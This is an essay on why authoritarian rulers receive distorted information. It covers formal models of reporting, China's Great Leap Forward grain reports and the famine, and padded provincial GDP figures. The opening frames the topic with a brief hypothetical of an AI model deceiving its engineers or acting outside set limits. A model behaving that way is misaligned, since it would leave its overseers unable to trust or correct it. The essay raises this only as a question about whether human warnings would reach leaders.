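# The dictator's information problem and the reporting of AI safety failures to the top

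## How rulers come to know less than their subordinates

The dictator's information problem is that authoritarian rulers tend to receive distorted or incomplete information because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why some rulers are overthrown by uprisings they didn't expect, and why others start wars or economic campaigns that better-informed subordinates could have warned against.

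The problem matters for artificial intelligence because the people who build an advanced system see how it behaves long before any political leader does. If engineers in a state AI programme saw signs that a model was deceiving them or acting outside the limits they had set, would they tell the leadership, and would the warning arrive intact? Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley have argued that China's record of handling disasters makes an AI catastrophe more likely there, but the theory of why rulers stay ignorant predates AI and applies well beyond China.

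### Hidden discontent and distorted reports

Writers often treat two problems as one. The first is that a ruler can't tell what his subjects think of him. A farmer who hates the regime cheers at the parade, and nobody, including the policeman beside him, knows what he thinks. The dictator's dilemma, a term made famous by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, covers only this problem. It is the idea that repression makes a ruler less secure because it hides how discontented people are.

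The other difficulty is that facts known lower in the hierarchy may not reach the top. A plant manager may have seen that a valve leaks when the ministry has not. Whether the ministry finds out depends on upward reporting, in which people pass what they observe to their superiors and on to the top leadership. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a superior tries to steer a subordinate who knows more and wants something different.

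When a ruler doesn't know about a technical hazard, the problem is distorted reports. A faulty valve leaks whether or not people support the ruler, and an inspector with the right instrument can find the leak. Repression affects what the ruler knows about the leak only by changing what people who know about it report.

### Wintrobe's dilemma

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship, Wintrobe (1998) starts by observing that a ruler cannot use force or money to find out whether people worship him or only act as if they do. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize for the lyre. Nero received their envoys first and invited them to dinner, where they begged him to sing. He concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

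The general argument is that a ruler who gains power also has more to fear. The more he threatens people, the more afraid they are to say anything that might displease him. They therefore say less, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure.

That last step does not always follow, because a strong police force also protects the ruler. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model to examine when Wintrobe's conclusion holds. In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as the mood at a rally. A popular ruler always gets a signal of support. An unpopular ruler is more likely to get the same signal when repression is higher, because frightened people also show support. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security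 forces. Mobilising guarantees his survival at a cost that falls as repression rises. Finally, the opposition decides whether to challenge him, and succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

After a cheering rally, both sides update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If p is the chance before the rally that the ruler is popular, and f is the chance that an unpopular ruler hears cheering anyway, the chance that he is popular becomes p / (p + (1 − p)f). The illustrative numbers in the table assume that p is 0.4, that holding power is worth 1, and that the opposition challenges the ruler once it believes the chance that he is unpopular is above 0.3.

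| | Mild regime | Moderate regime | Severe regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unpopular ruler hears cheering | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | 87% | 57% | 43% |
| Cost of mobilising | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| What happens after cheering | Nobody challenges and the ruler does nothing | The ruler does nothing and the opposition challenges | The ruler mobilises, perhaps for no reason |

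Under mild repression the ruler faces no dilemma, because he can learn something from cheering. Under severe repression he disbelieves the cheering and can easily call out the police. The danger lies between these extremes, when he gambles that the applause is real. Gehlbach and his co-authors place the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu in this middle range. In late 1989 he appeared on a balcony in Bucharest before a crowd that his own party officials had assembled. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

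A managed election can make the gamble less risky. The regime lets itself win whenever it is popular, and when it is unpopular it fakes a win rarely enough that the opposition still finds a victory convincing. With the illustrative figures for the moderate regime, such an election raises the ruler's chance of surviving without mobilisation from 57% to about 82%. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), the published version of the paper, notes that a ruler who has this gentler tool may choose to repress more.

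For technical hazards, the important feature of the model is that the ruler and the opposition are equally uninformed. The model includes no official who knows the truth and must decide whether to report it.

### Rulers who built ways to find out

Communist rulers knew that they had an information problem and spent heavily on it. *Dictatorship and Information* (Dimitrov 2023), a study of Bulgaria and China based on archives and ninety-six interviews, argues that rulers can solve this problem by designing institutions that collect information and pass it to decision makers. Dimitrov acknowledges that rulers were still sometimes surprised. East Germany's leaders had too little warning of the workers' unrest of 1953, which spread to fourteen of fifteen provinces. In April 1999 China's security ministries missed the emails and bulletin-board posts that 10,000 Falun Gong followers used to arrange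 a gathering outside the leadership compound in Beijing.

But he also cites other cases. In 1983 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, forecast that opposition would grow out of the peace movement in the churches, and that environmental and human rights groups would follow. Its later reports confirmed the forecast. In 2005 the Beijing police sent a text message to every mobile phone registered in the city, telling people to stay away from an anti-Japanese march planned for 1 May, and the march did not take place.

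Much recent research looks at elections, tolerated protests and livelier newspapers as sources of information for autocrats, but these inform citizens and scholars at the same time. Dimitrov thinks that communist governments relied far more on internal channels whose reports only insiders saw, and that the public ones served mainly to make the government look responsive. He also finds that institutions that report on past events and support repression usually develop first, while those that anticipate trouble, so that the government can prevent it with concessions, come later.

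Good information does not always keep a ruler in power. In the summer of 1989 the Bulgarian leader Todor Zhivkov knew about the popular unrest and about a plot against him inside the Politburo, but he still lost power in November.

This is a strong objection to the view that dictators are poorly informed, but it applies only in part to technical hazards. An informant who reports grumbling in a factory exposes other people, while an engineer who reports a flaw in his own project exposes himself and his superiors. Few people outside the project have the skill to see the flaw, so even a secret police that is very good at monitoring opinion can miss it. For hazards of this kind, the ruler needs an independent channel that carries information to the top without passing through the people it could embarrass.

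### Losses along the chain of command

The idea that hierarchies lose information as it moves up came from the study of ordinary offices and firms rather than dictatorships. The economist Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), compared reporting through an organisation to the children's game of whispering a message down a line. Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), calculated that if officials in a seven-level office each drop half of what reaches them, the top receives one sixty-fourth of what the bottom collected. In the same year, Oliver Williamson argued that if each layer of management in a firm carries out only a fraction of what its superior intended, the losses compound and eventually limit how large the firm can profitably grow.

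Bad news can fail to reach the top even when most officials are honest most of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that it must pass through five levels, and each level passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding a second, independent chain of the same kind raises that chance to 1 − (1 − 0.328)², or about 55%, because the news is lost only if both chains fail.

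| Arrangement | Chance that the news arrives |
|---|---|
| One chain, five levels, each passing on 80% | 33% |
| Two such chains that share their top two levels | 49% |
| Two fully separate chains | 55% |
| One chain, five levels, each passing on 90% | 59% |
| One chain of two levels, each passing on 80% | 64% |

Removing three of the five levels helps more than duplicating all five, and a second channel loses much of its value if it runs through the same two senior officials. The weakest assumption is that the two channels are independent. If one political campaign frightens officials in both channels in the same month, the second adds much less than the table shows.

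In this model, silence is only weak evidence of safety, and a leader who treats it as an all-clear underestimates the risk. Suppose the leadership thinks there is a 10% chance that some hazard exists, and nobody sends false alarms. Hearing nothing through the single five-level chain should lower that estimate only to about 7%, because two out of three real warnings would have been lost on the way.

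As remedies, Downs suggested giving several offices overlapping responsibilities, letting superiors bypass the levels directly below them, and using sources outside the organisation. An autocrat has reasons to dislike all of these. Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe the trade-off in *Authoritarian Institutions*. Free media would reveal what officials are hiding to the ruler, but also to citizens, who might learn about the ruler's own corruption or about each other's willingness to protest. Secret services keep the information from the public, but the ruler must share power with whoever runs them. Their earlier work with Sergei Guriev found that dictatorships with more oil had less media freedom, a pattern that disappears among democracies. They argue that a ruler without oil depends on bureaucrats who do their jobs, so he tolerates journalists who watch them, while an oil-rich ruler can remain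 uninformed.

### The price of speaking up

The figure of 0.8 stands in for a decision, and a second model opens it up. A subordinate has found something wrong. If he reports it, he pays a penalty M for bringing the news and collects a reward R for candour. If he conceals it, he faces a chance q that someone discovers the concealment, and then pays a penalty C. Reporting beats concealing when R − M is greater than −qC, which rearranges to

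q × C + R > M.

For illustration, if C = 10, R = 0 and M = 3, the subordinate reports only if he puts the chance of discovery above 0.3. Doubling M to 6 raises the threshold to 0.6. With M at 3 and a reward of 2, it falls to 0.1. If M exceeds C and there is no reward, he stays silent even when he is certain that someone will find out.

For technical hazards, q deserves the most attention. Hidden discontent tends to surface in protests, but a design flaw may go unnoticed for years, and its concealment is discovered only if the flaw causes an accident or an outsider able to recognise it happens to look. An official who expects to hold another post by then can assume an even lower q. The rarer the disaster, the less reason officials have to report the risk, however large the disaster would be, unless C grows in proportion.

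Raising C encourages officials to report early. With C at 20, the threshold in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.15. But raising C also discourages late reports, because people who have already kept quiet must confess their earlier silence to report the flaw now. Their penalty for speaking becomes M plus C, or 13 in the original example, against at most 10 for continued concealment. An amnesty for late reports would remove this deterrent, but it would also somewhat weaken the incentive to report early, since officials who expect forgiveness have less reason to hurry.

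The same calculation recurs at each level. A section head who receives the engineer's report faces his own M and q. Even if the engineer was brave, escalation (deliberately raising a problem above the level where it was found) can stop with the section head.

### Loyalty in place of competence

Rulers also choose their subordinates. Egorov and Sonin (2026) argue in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that repression makes rulers more likely to choose people who understand less.

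Their model gives the ruler one adviser, who receives an imperfect signal of whether the ruler is vulnerable to a challenger. The adviser's competence is the accuracy of that signal. If the adviser reports danger, the ruler adopts a safe policy that lowers his payoff, and he survives. If the adviser hides the danger, a vulnerable ruler falls and the challenger rewards the adviser. If the ruler survives anyway, he discovers the lie and punishes the adviser. The adviser therefore weighs his expected gain from betrayal against his wage for honesty.

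A more competent adviser will betray a ruler for a smaller bribe, because he can better tell when betrayal is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that rulers are vulnerable one time in five, the wage for honesty is 1 and the penalty for lying is 4. When an adviser whose signals are right 60% of the time sees a sign of danger, the chance that the ruler really is vulnerable is only 27%. A lie would probably end in punishment, so he needs a bribe of more than 14 to risk it. For an adviser whose signals are right 90% of the time, the chance is 69%, and a bribe of a little over 3 is enough.

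The ruler cannot tell how close an adviser is to the opposition, so he weighs accurate advice against the risk of betrayal. The more he stands to lose by falling from power, the less competent, and so less dangerous, an adviser he picks. Past repression raises those stakes, since in the model a ruler who has killed his rivals can expect his successor to kill him. Repression lowers the chance of a challenge now, but by leading him to choose less competent advisers, it makes a disastrous mistake more likely. Egorov and Sonin call the end state an informational bubble and stress that a fully rational ruler can reach it.

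In Egorov and Sonin's formal model, the adviser lies in order to change sides, a motive that an engineer with a faulty design is unlikely to have. Egorov and Sonin say that their historical examples, from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War to the invasion of Ukraine, involved inner circles that failed to advise, not treason. Their argument about how leaders select advisers still applies to technical hazards. A leader who has surrounded himself with people chosen because they pose no threat to him may receive an accurate warning and have nobody around him who understands it.

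The Chinese evidence on whether rulers sacrifice competence for loyalty is mixed. In their 2024 survey, Egorov and Sonin cite research on the Cultural Revolution, Mao's upheaval of 1966 to 1976, which found that the purges fell on the most competent members of the elite. They also cite a study of the decades after Mao that credits the party with escaping this problem by rotating officials through posts and promoting them systematically, and another that finds nepotism at the very top. A study of 12,000 military appointments suggests that loyalty counts for more, relative to combat experience, when the leadership worries more about domestic enemies than foreign ones.

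### Cadre evaluation

In China, the penalty M is unusually explicit. Under the party-state's cadre evaluation system, each level of government sets targets for the leaders of the level below, usually for a year at a time, then scores and compares them to decide promotions and punishments. A report by the American think tank FPRI (2024) says most scholars would agree that this system best explains how local officials behave, including their habit of setting aside central policy in favour of local interests.

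The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024), drawing on the political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Li Lianjiang, distinguishes hard targets from soft ones. Hard targets are binding and measurable. Officials put these first and tend to postpone soft targets, which are neither binding nor measurable. Some hard targets are also veto targets, meaning that failing one cancels an official's other achievements in that year's evaluation. Economic growth has often had this status, though whether growth figures decide promotions is disputed.

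The pressure affects the data because the officials being evaluated, or people who work for them, often supply the numbers. In the model above, the penalty might be 3 for missing an ordinary target and 12 for missing a veto target, which wipes out a year's work. If C is still 10 and candour earns no reward, officials who miss a veto target do better to conceal it, however likely they are to be caught. The centre can respond by making concealment a veto offence as well. If that raises C to 24, honesty becomes the better choice only when the centre can catch more than half of the cheats.

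Hazards that no target covers are a different problem, because officials have little reason to pay attention to them. Emerald's *Pressure on officials will hinder policy in China* (2018) counted four separate evaluation instruments for local officials, with a wide array of quantitative targets, and expected high pressure and low rewards to make officials indifferent to everything outside the targets. A new kind of danger is at first outside the targets, so an official gains nothing by looking for it and loses little by learning of it late.

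The targets keep changing. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that the ranking of soft, hard and veto targets no longer captures how evaluation works under Xi. In February 2026, The Star's *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* described a forceful campaign to teach officials a "correct" view of performance in office, which analysts read as a move to play down headline growth. New criteria can relieve the pressure on one number and put it on another, and upward reporting is also affected by who else is judged on that number. Where a county's failure also counts against the city above it, the city's leaders have the same reason as the county's to let the bad figure go unreported, so the city is no longer an independent check on the county's reports.

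## Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 the Chinese leadership judged rural officials by how much grain their areas grew, and relied on the same officials to report it. Mao Zedong had just begun the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly by merging villages into communes and moving farm workers into steelmaking and construction. The harvest fell by about 15% in 1959 and by a similar proportion in 1960, and the famine killed more people than any other on record.

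*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites death toll estimates ranging from 16.5 million (demographer Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (historian Frank Dikötter, 2010), with Judith Banister's 1987 estimate at 30 million. In 1959, with the famine already under way, the government exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

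### From the commune to Beijing

On 8 June 1958 village officials in a Henan commune announced a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes a hectare. Chinese fields averaged about 1.6 tonnes of grain a hectare that year. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists the claims that followed. The claimed wheat record rose to 2,394 jin per mu three days later, to 4,353 in Hubei on 18 June and to 5,103 in Hebei on 30 June. For rice, Fujian claimed 3,275 jin in July, and by 5 September Guangdong had claimed 60,437, or roughly 450 tonnes a hectare. People called making such claims "launching sputniks", after the Soviet satellite of the year before.

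A county that reported its true yield would have looked ordinary in May but like a failure by July, because its neighbours were exaggerating theirs. In the reporting model, each exaggeration raised M, the penalty for bringing bad news. Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete, and he had recently shown that he disliked caution. Pan Fusheng, the party leader of Henan, lost his post over his doubts about Mao's policies, while Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter, to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body.

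Harvest claims went up from commune to county, prefecture and province, and provincial leaders reported to Beijing. Small exaggerations at each level could add up to a large one. If each of those four levels added 20%, for illustration, Beijing would hear of a harvest about 2.07 times the real one (1.2⁴). All twenty-two provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 output, by very different amounts.

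| Province | Claimed output, 1958 (million tonnes) | Corrected output (million tonnes) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 192% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

Central leaders had few ways to check the grain reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the inflated "sputnik" harvest claims, and local officials staged the tours that central leaders took of the countryside. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices of its own and depended on local bureaus that answered to local governments. Its director then, Xue Muqiao, later wrote that he had advised provincial bureau heads to report whatever farm figures would please their provincial leaders, and to keep the real ones in case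 the centre asked for them. If they followed his advice, provincial offices had correct figures throughout the famine.

The leaders knew that the claims were padded. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate that allowed for exaggeration. It put the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. The figure was later corrected to about 200 million tonnes.

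A superior who knows how much his subordinates exaggerate can correct for it, as the boss does in the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of yes-men. Tan could not do this with one discount for the whole country, because provinces exaggerated by different amounts. Halving every claim would have been right for Sichuan, but it would have made Jilin appear to have lost over 40% of its crop and still put Shandong's grain at twice the real amount.

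### Provincial leaders and promotion

Some provinces went to much greater extremes than others, and Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, examined whether their leaders' party rank explained the difference. The Politburo, with about twenty people, ranked above the Central Committee's full members, who ranked above its alternate members. According to *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011), most Politburo members had helped found the party, gone through the Long March or fought as guerrillas before 1949, and others had little chance of joining them. Full members were therefore near the top of their careers. Alternates could still hope to become full members, which brought far more status, privilege and power, so they had more to gain from impressing Mao.

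Kung and Chen measured radicalism by how much excess grain a province handed over. The excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher in provinces run by alternate members than in those run by full members, a difference associated with about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They calculated that rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

Those numbers are now in doubt. In a 2023 *Expression of Concern*, the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned that the article may have misreported some of its models and compiled its indicators incorrectly, which would make its core findings unreliable. The authors say the original data are unavailable.

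Kung (2014) had already returned to the question with a different design in *The Emperor Strikes Back*. He compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should be alike in most other ways. The gap in grain procurement between these leaders was three times the average gap between full and alternate members. He suggests that this is why Mao promoted a few radical but lower-ranked full members shortly before the Leap, to show the rest that effort could still be rewarded.

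The editors refer readers to this article and to a re-examination by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao for discussion of the errors. A career motive remains plausible, but the 16.83% figure is too shaky to rely on. It also describes grain taken from villages, which is only indirect evidence of what leaders reported.

### Quotas and the real harvest

Beijing decided how much grain each province had to deliver, the provincial party secretary divided that quota among prefectures, and the prefectures divided their shares among counties. The state collected the grain after the autumn harvest, mostly in October and November, and villagers lived on what remained. From 1955, the rules had fixed quotas for three years at a time based on past yields. Fan and colleagues write that in 1958 the basis changed to the estimated harvest for the coming year, just as local officials began inflating their grain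 targets.

The leadership acted on the imaginary surplus in other ways. At one point it seriously worried about what to do with so much grain. Mao proposed sowing less, and the area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. That year net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes, and the state procured at least 10% more grain from a harvest that was 15% smaller.

But the quota system could starve people even if every official told the truth. Let E be the expected harvest per person, S the amount that villagers must keep for food and seed, and H the harvest that actually comes in. If the state takes E − S, villagers keep

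H − (E − S) = S − (E − H).

Villagers go short by the gap between the expected harvest and the real one. If officials have inflated the expected harvest by a fraction c, villagers lose a further cE. The table shows an illustrative case in which each person needs 250 kg and every harvest is 15% below normal.

| Kilograms per person | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 300 |
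| Quota with honest reports | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 255 |
| Left in the village, honest reports | 190 | 205 |
| Left in the village, claims 20% too high | 110 | 145 |

With honest reports, both regions fall short, and the one with the better farmland ends up hungrier because it lost more grain and the quota stayed the same.

To avoid relying on false reports, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's harvest from weather, the suitability of the land for grain, rural population and land area, using a formula fitted to years outside the Leap. They then compared harvests in nineteen provinces with deaths in the following year. The two were unrelated in ordinary years, but in the famine years, provinces that produced more grain per person had higher death rates. They found the same relationship within provinces using data on 511 counties, where they measured the famine's severity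 by the number of survivors born in each year.

They also calculated that the 1959 harvest left rural people with an average of 2,329 calories a day after procurement. That is more than the 1,871 they estimated were needed for heavy labour and healthy children, and nearly three times the 804 needed to stay alive. Mass starvation therefore required a very unequal distribution of food among villages. They attribute 32–43% of the deaths to procurement that could not adjust to the actual harvest. Measures of political zeal added little in their regressions. A one standard deviation rise in their zeal index was associated with a 0.02 standard deviation rise in deaths during the famine, compared with about 0.5 for the same rise in productivity.

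The quotas were rigid for several reasons. Beijing often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, and the Anti-Right purges of 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who could have helped. Meng and colleagues add that rigid quotas may have been a defence against lying. Local leaders had often under-reported their harvests to keep grain back, and they could gain nothing by this if a year's report did not affect that year's quota. But a rigid quota also meant that a truthful report of a bad harvest could not lower it.

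### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

When the party leadership met at Lushan in July 1959, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter criticising the excesses of the Leap and the widespread false reporting of yields. Meng and colleagues describe him as the only senior leader known to have voiced concern about a possible famine, though Fan and colleagues note that the letter itself did not mention famine. Mao treated the letter as an attack and purged him.

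Lower officials could conclude from Peng's case that reporting bad news was dangerous. Peng was one of the country's most senior soldiers, and he had made his criticism in a letter to Mao. One of his complaints was about false reports, a problem a ruler might have wanted to know about. A county secretary with a failed harvest had none of Peng's standing, and he would also have to explain why his figures had been so high the year before.

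The purge of Peng came a few months before the state collected the 1959 harvest. Fan and colleagues write that the purge frightened local officials, who went on reporting high yields and covered up the growing number of deaths. Meng and colleagues think that if the other leaders had believed Peng, they could have lowered procurement that autumn and reduced the death toll.

Many leaders did not believe that output had fallen or that more people were dying, and they argued that if it were true, lax enforcement of the collective system was to blame. Because villages had hidden grain in the past, a truthful report of a poor harvest looked just like hoarding, and the party sometimes ran fierce campaigns against hidden stores. An official who told the truth therefore risked punishment, with little hope that anyone would send food.

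### What the provinces knew

Fan and colleagues tried to establish who knew about the famine by looking at who moved grain. Beijing controlled how much grain left each province. From 1958 provincial governments decided how much of the grain they collected to return to villages, and local officials could draw on the granaries without telling the centre. Using data from 1954 to 1966, they tested whether each of these flows responded to how badly a province was doing. The table shows the estimated change in each flow for every tonne by which a province's harvest fell below the 1955–57 average.

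| Year | Grain sent out of the province (tonnes) | Grain returned to villages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | −0.28 | +0.22 |
| 1956 (floods) | −0.29 | +0.26 |
| 1959 | +0.04 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) | +0.15 |
| 1960 | −0.04 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) | +0.11 |
| 1961 | −0.12 | +0.05 |

Beijing took less grain from provinces that lost their crops in the floods of the mid-1950s, but it did not do the same for provinces hit by famine in 1959 and 1960, although provincial officials were already returning grain to the worst-hit areas. Fan and colleagues find the same difference between the provincial and central responses when they measure the famine's severity by deaths or by the number of children who survived. They conclude that provincial leaders knew about the famine in 1959 and that Beijing was largely unaware of it until late 1960.

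On this reading, procurement became rigid because the centre lacked information. Fan and colleagues point out that provinces whose harvests fell tended to deliver less in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. Meng and colleagues regard the rigidity as a permanent feature of the system in the 1950s and 1960s, and cite evidence that even in 1954 relief was out of proportion to the losses.

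There are two problems with inferring from the grain flows that Beijing was ignorant. First, a new system introduced in 1958 based each province's net deliveries on 1957 levels, so transfers might have failed to respond in 1959 even if Beijing had been well informed. Second, the inference assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, draws on Chinese state archives to argue that the failure of the Leap was quickly evident and "purposefully ignored".

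Fan and colleagues mention that a few local officials reported grain shortages to the centre in 1959. The centre expressed concern and told them to find their own solutions. Some months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse.

None of the three studies isolates the share of deaths that false reporting caused. The estimate of 32–43% does not depend on false reporting, but it leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, which may include inflated claims. False reports help most in explaining what rigid quotas cannot, such as why the leadership sowed less grain and exported more in 1959. They also help explain the delay in relief. Under the same quotas, honest reporting would probably not have prevented hunger in the winter of 1959. But the country's granaries held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960, and a better-informed government that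 wanted to help could have released some of it months earlier.

### How the news got through

At least a million people died in Xinyang prefecture, Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960. The prefecture's leaders hid the deaths and stopped people from fleeing. Mao learned of the deaths only in late October 1960, about a year after they began.

Mao then sent his colleagues to different parts of the country to find out more, and asked his own security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Fan et al. suspect that he no longer trusted his colleagues to tell him the truth. The guards were a small independent source, since they had made no claims about the harvest and had no quota to meet. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area of Hunan in early 1961, and only then understood how false the reported yields had been and how far the famine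 had spread. A long stay in a familiar place probably made it harder for local officials to mislead him than an official tour would have.

Some news may have reached the leadership earlier. Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response to the summer of 1960, when the government began sending workers back to their villages and relaxing the communes, while Fan and colleagues see no organised relief until early 1961. In 1961 China imported 5.81 million tonnes of grain, and Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from 10.1 million to 2.1 million. After the famine, statisticians recalculated the harvests of the Leap years, which is why the official series shows about 200 million tonnes for 1958.

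## Local growth figures and officials' promotions

Chinese officials still report numbers that affect their careers, but the penalty for a bad number is much milder than it was under Mao. A party secretary who reports a poor year may lose a promotion to a rival, but he is unlikely to be purged as Peng Dehuai was. In 1998 the Communist Party's personnel department issued rules that made economic growth part of how superiors evaluate local leaders. The statisticians who measure that growth formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), but *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that local governments fund the local statistical bureaus and decide who in them gets promoted.

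In the mid-1990s, the provinces' GDP figures added up to 4–6% less than the national total calculated by the NBS. After 2003 they added up to more, and from 2006 the excess was about 5%. The new evaluation rules may explain the switch, though it came five years after they were introduced.

### Whether growth wins promotion

Padding growth figures makes sense only if officials believe that growth helps their careers. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

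*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) came to the opposite conclusion about the party's elite, finding no evidence that strong growth brought Central Committee members higher rank at any party congress since the economic reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue that a province collected all played substantial roles. The study used a method that can estimate what goes with higher rank when the party reveals only part of the ranking.

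The two studies measure different things, which may partly explain why their findings conflict. A governor can become provincial party secretary without rising far in the Central Committee's ranking. The revenue result suggests that superiors reward what they can verify, because tax money, unlike GDP, arrives in the central treasury. Shih and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that promotions serve the immediate needs of the regime and its leaders more than broad goals such as growth.

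Growth and connections may also work together. In *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim studied provincial leaders between 1993 and 2009, and counted leaders as connected if they had once worked in the same branch of government as a top politician. Growth was more strongly associated with promotion for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. Growth figures originate at lower levels of government. According to the literature review in *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016), the evidence that growth affects careers is also more robust at those levels, although the effect is not always a promotion.

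In the reporting model, this dispute is about the size of M, the penalty for bringing bad news. M doesn't have to be large to affect what officials report. An official who only suspects that a high number might help him has a reason to report one, and his superiors see only the growth he reports.

### Electricity use and leadership changes

To detect padded GDP figures, an outsider needs a second figure that nobody has much reason to fake. Jeremy Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, used electricity consumption, which tends to rise with output because factories, shops and homes all need power. Electricity figures rarely make headlines as GDP does, so officials gain little by altering them.

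Suppose a province's economy really grows by g, its officials add p percentage points of padding, and its electricity use grows by e. The gap between reported GDP growth and electricity growth is then

D = (g − e) + p.

A large gap can arise without padding, because g − e varies with a province's mix of industries. Growth in steelmaking uses much more electricity than growth in banking. A province that pads by the same amount every year therefore looks just like an honest province with many banks. To tell them apart, Wallace looked for times when p should rise but g − e should not.

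He chose changes of leadership because an outgoing leader wants a strong record while his superiors decide on his next post, and a new one may want to look as if he has made an immediate difference. Provincial leaders have five-year terms but often move before the end. Provinces therefore change leaders in different years, which allows a statistical test to separate the effect of turnover from that of a national boom or slump.

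Wallace counted a year as a turnover year if the province changed its party secretary, its governor or both. He compared turnover years with other years in thirty provinces from 2000 to 2009, adjusting for industrial growth, income per person and the size of the service sector. Relative to electricity growth, reported GDP growth was about 0.9 to 1 percentage point higher in turnover years.

Wallace repeated the test with quarterly electricity production data for 2001–08, adjusting for power traded between provinces. The difference was slightly over 1 percentage point in some versions and over 1.5 in others. He points out that an extra 1.5 points could turn a province with a middling growth rate of 10% into a top performer at 11.5%.

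Electricity output grew faster than GDP by an average of 0.48 points in turnover years and 2.94 points in the years just after. This suggests that departing leaders pad the figures more than new ones do. A new leader may even prefer a low first figure, because a low base makes later growth easier to show.

Wallace acknowledges that leaders might really stimulate the economy before a move by encouraging spending that needs little electricity. He argues that such a stimulus would show up mainly in services and construction, and the turnover effect survives when he accounts for both. The test still depends on honestly reported electricity figures, and it detects a pattern but doesn't identify individual false reports. It also can't show when a leader learned that he was up for promotion, since outsiders see only the announcement.

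Wallace also doubts that the centre is simply fooled, because senior officials seem to know about the padding. A local leader who reports a high number may be showing them that he understands how the political system works. Bureaucrats may instead raise the figure to show respect for a departing boss or to persuade the centre not to send a reformer. If superiors already discount the number, they lose less information than the size of the padding suggests.

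The national figures look suspicious too. After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, official GDP growth fell only to 6.8% in the last quarter of 2008, but at the start of 2009 electricity production was about 10% lower than a year earlier. Provincial officials' career incentives can't easily explain why the national series is so smooth, because the NBS calculates national GDP itself. But the central government had its own reasons to reassure the public.

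### Growth seen from satellites

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with night-time light recorded by satellites. He estimated the elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when night-time light rises by 1%. If all governments reported honestly and their economies used light in similar ways, the elasticity should not depend on the type of regime. He found that it is larger in authoritarian countries, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

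That figure is a proportion of growth, so a government whose economy grew by 5% would report 6.75%. After ten years at those rates, the economy would be 63% larger, but the official series would show it as 92% larger.

Autocracies might use a different amount of light per unit of output than democracies do. The 2018 version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, finds that none of economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification explains the difference. The difference is also larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate growth at these times, and it is hard to see why street lighting would follow the same pattern. But some unmeasured difference between regimes could inflate the estimate of exaggeration, and an average across autocracies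 may not hold for China.

The more serious limitation for studying upward reporting is that night-time light data can't show whether subordinates deceived the ruler or the ruler ordered the exaggeration. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's paper cites the Soviet census of 1937, when the state executed the civil servants in charge because it disliked their findings. In that case the statisticians had reported unwelcome news and the leadership suppressed it.

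### Tax receipts and the national accounts

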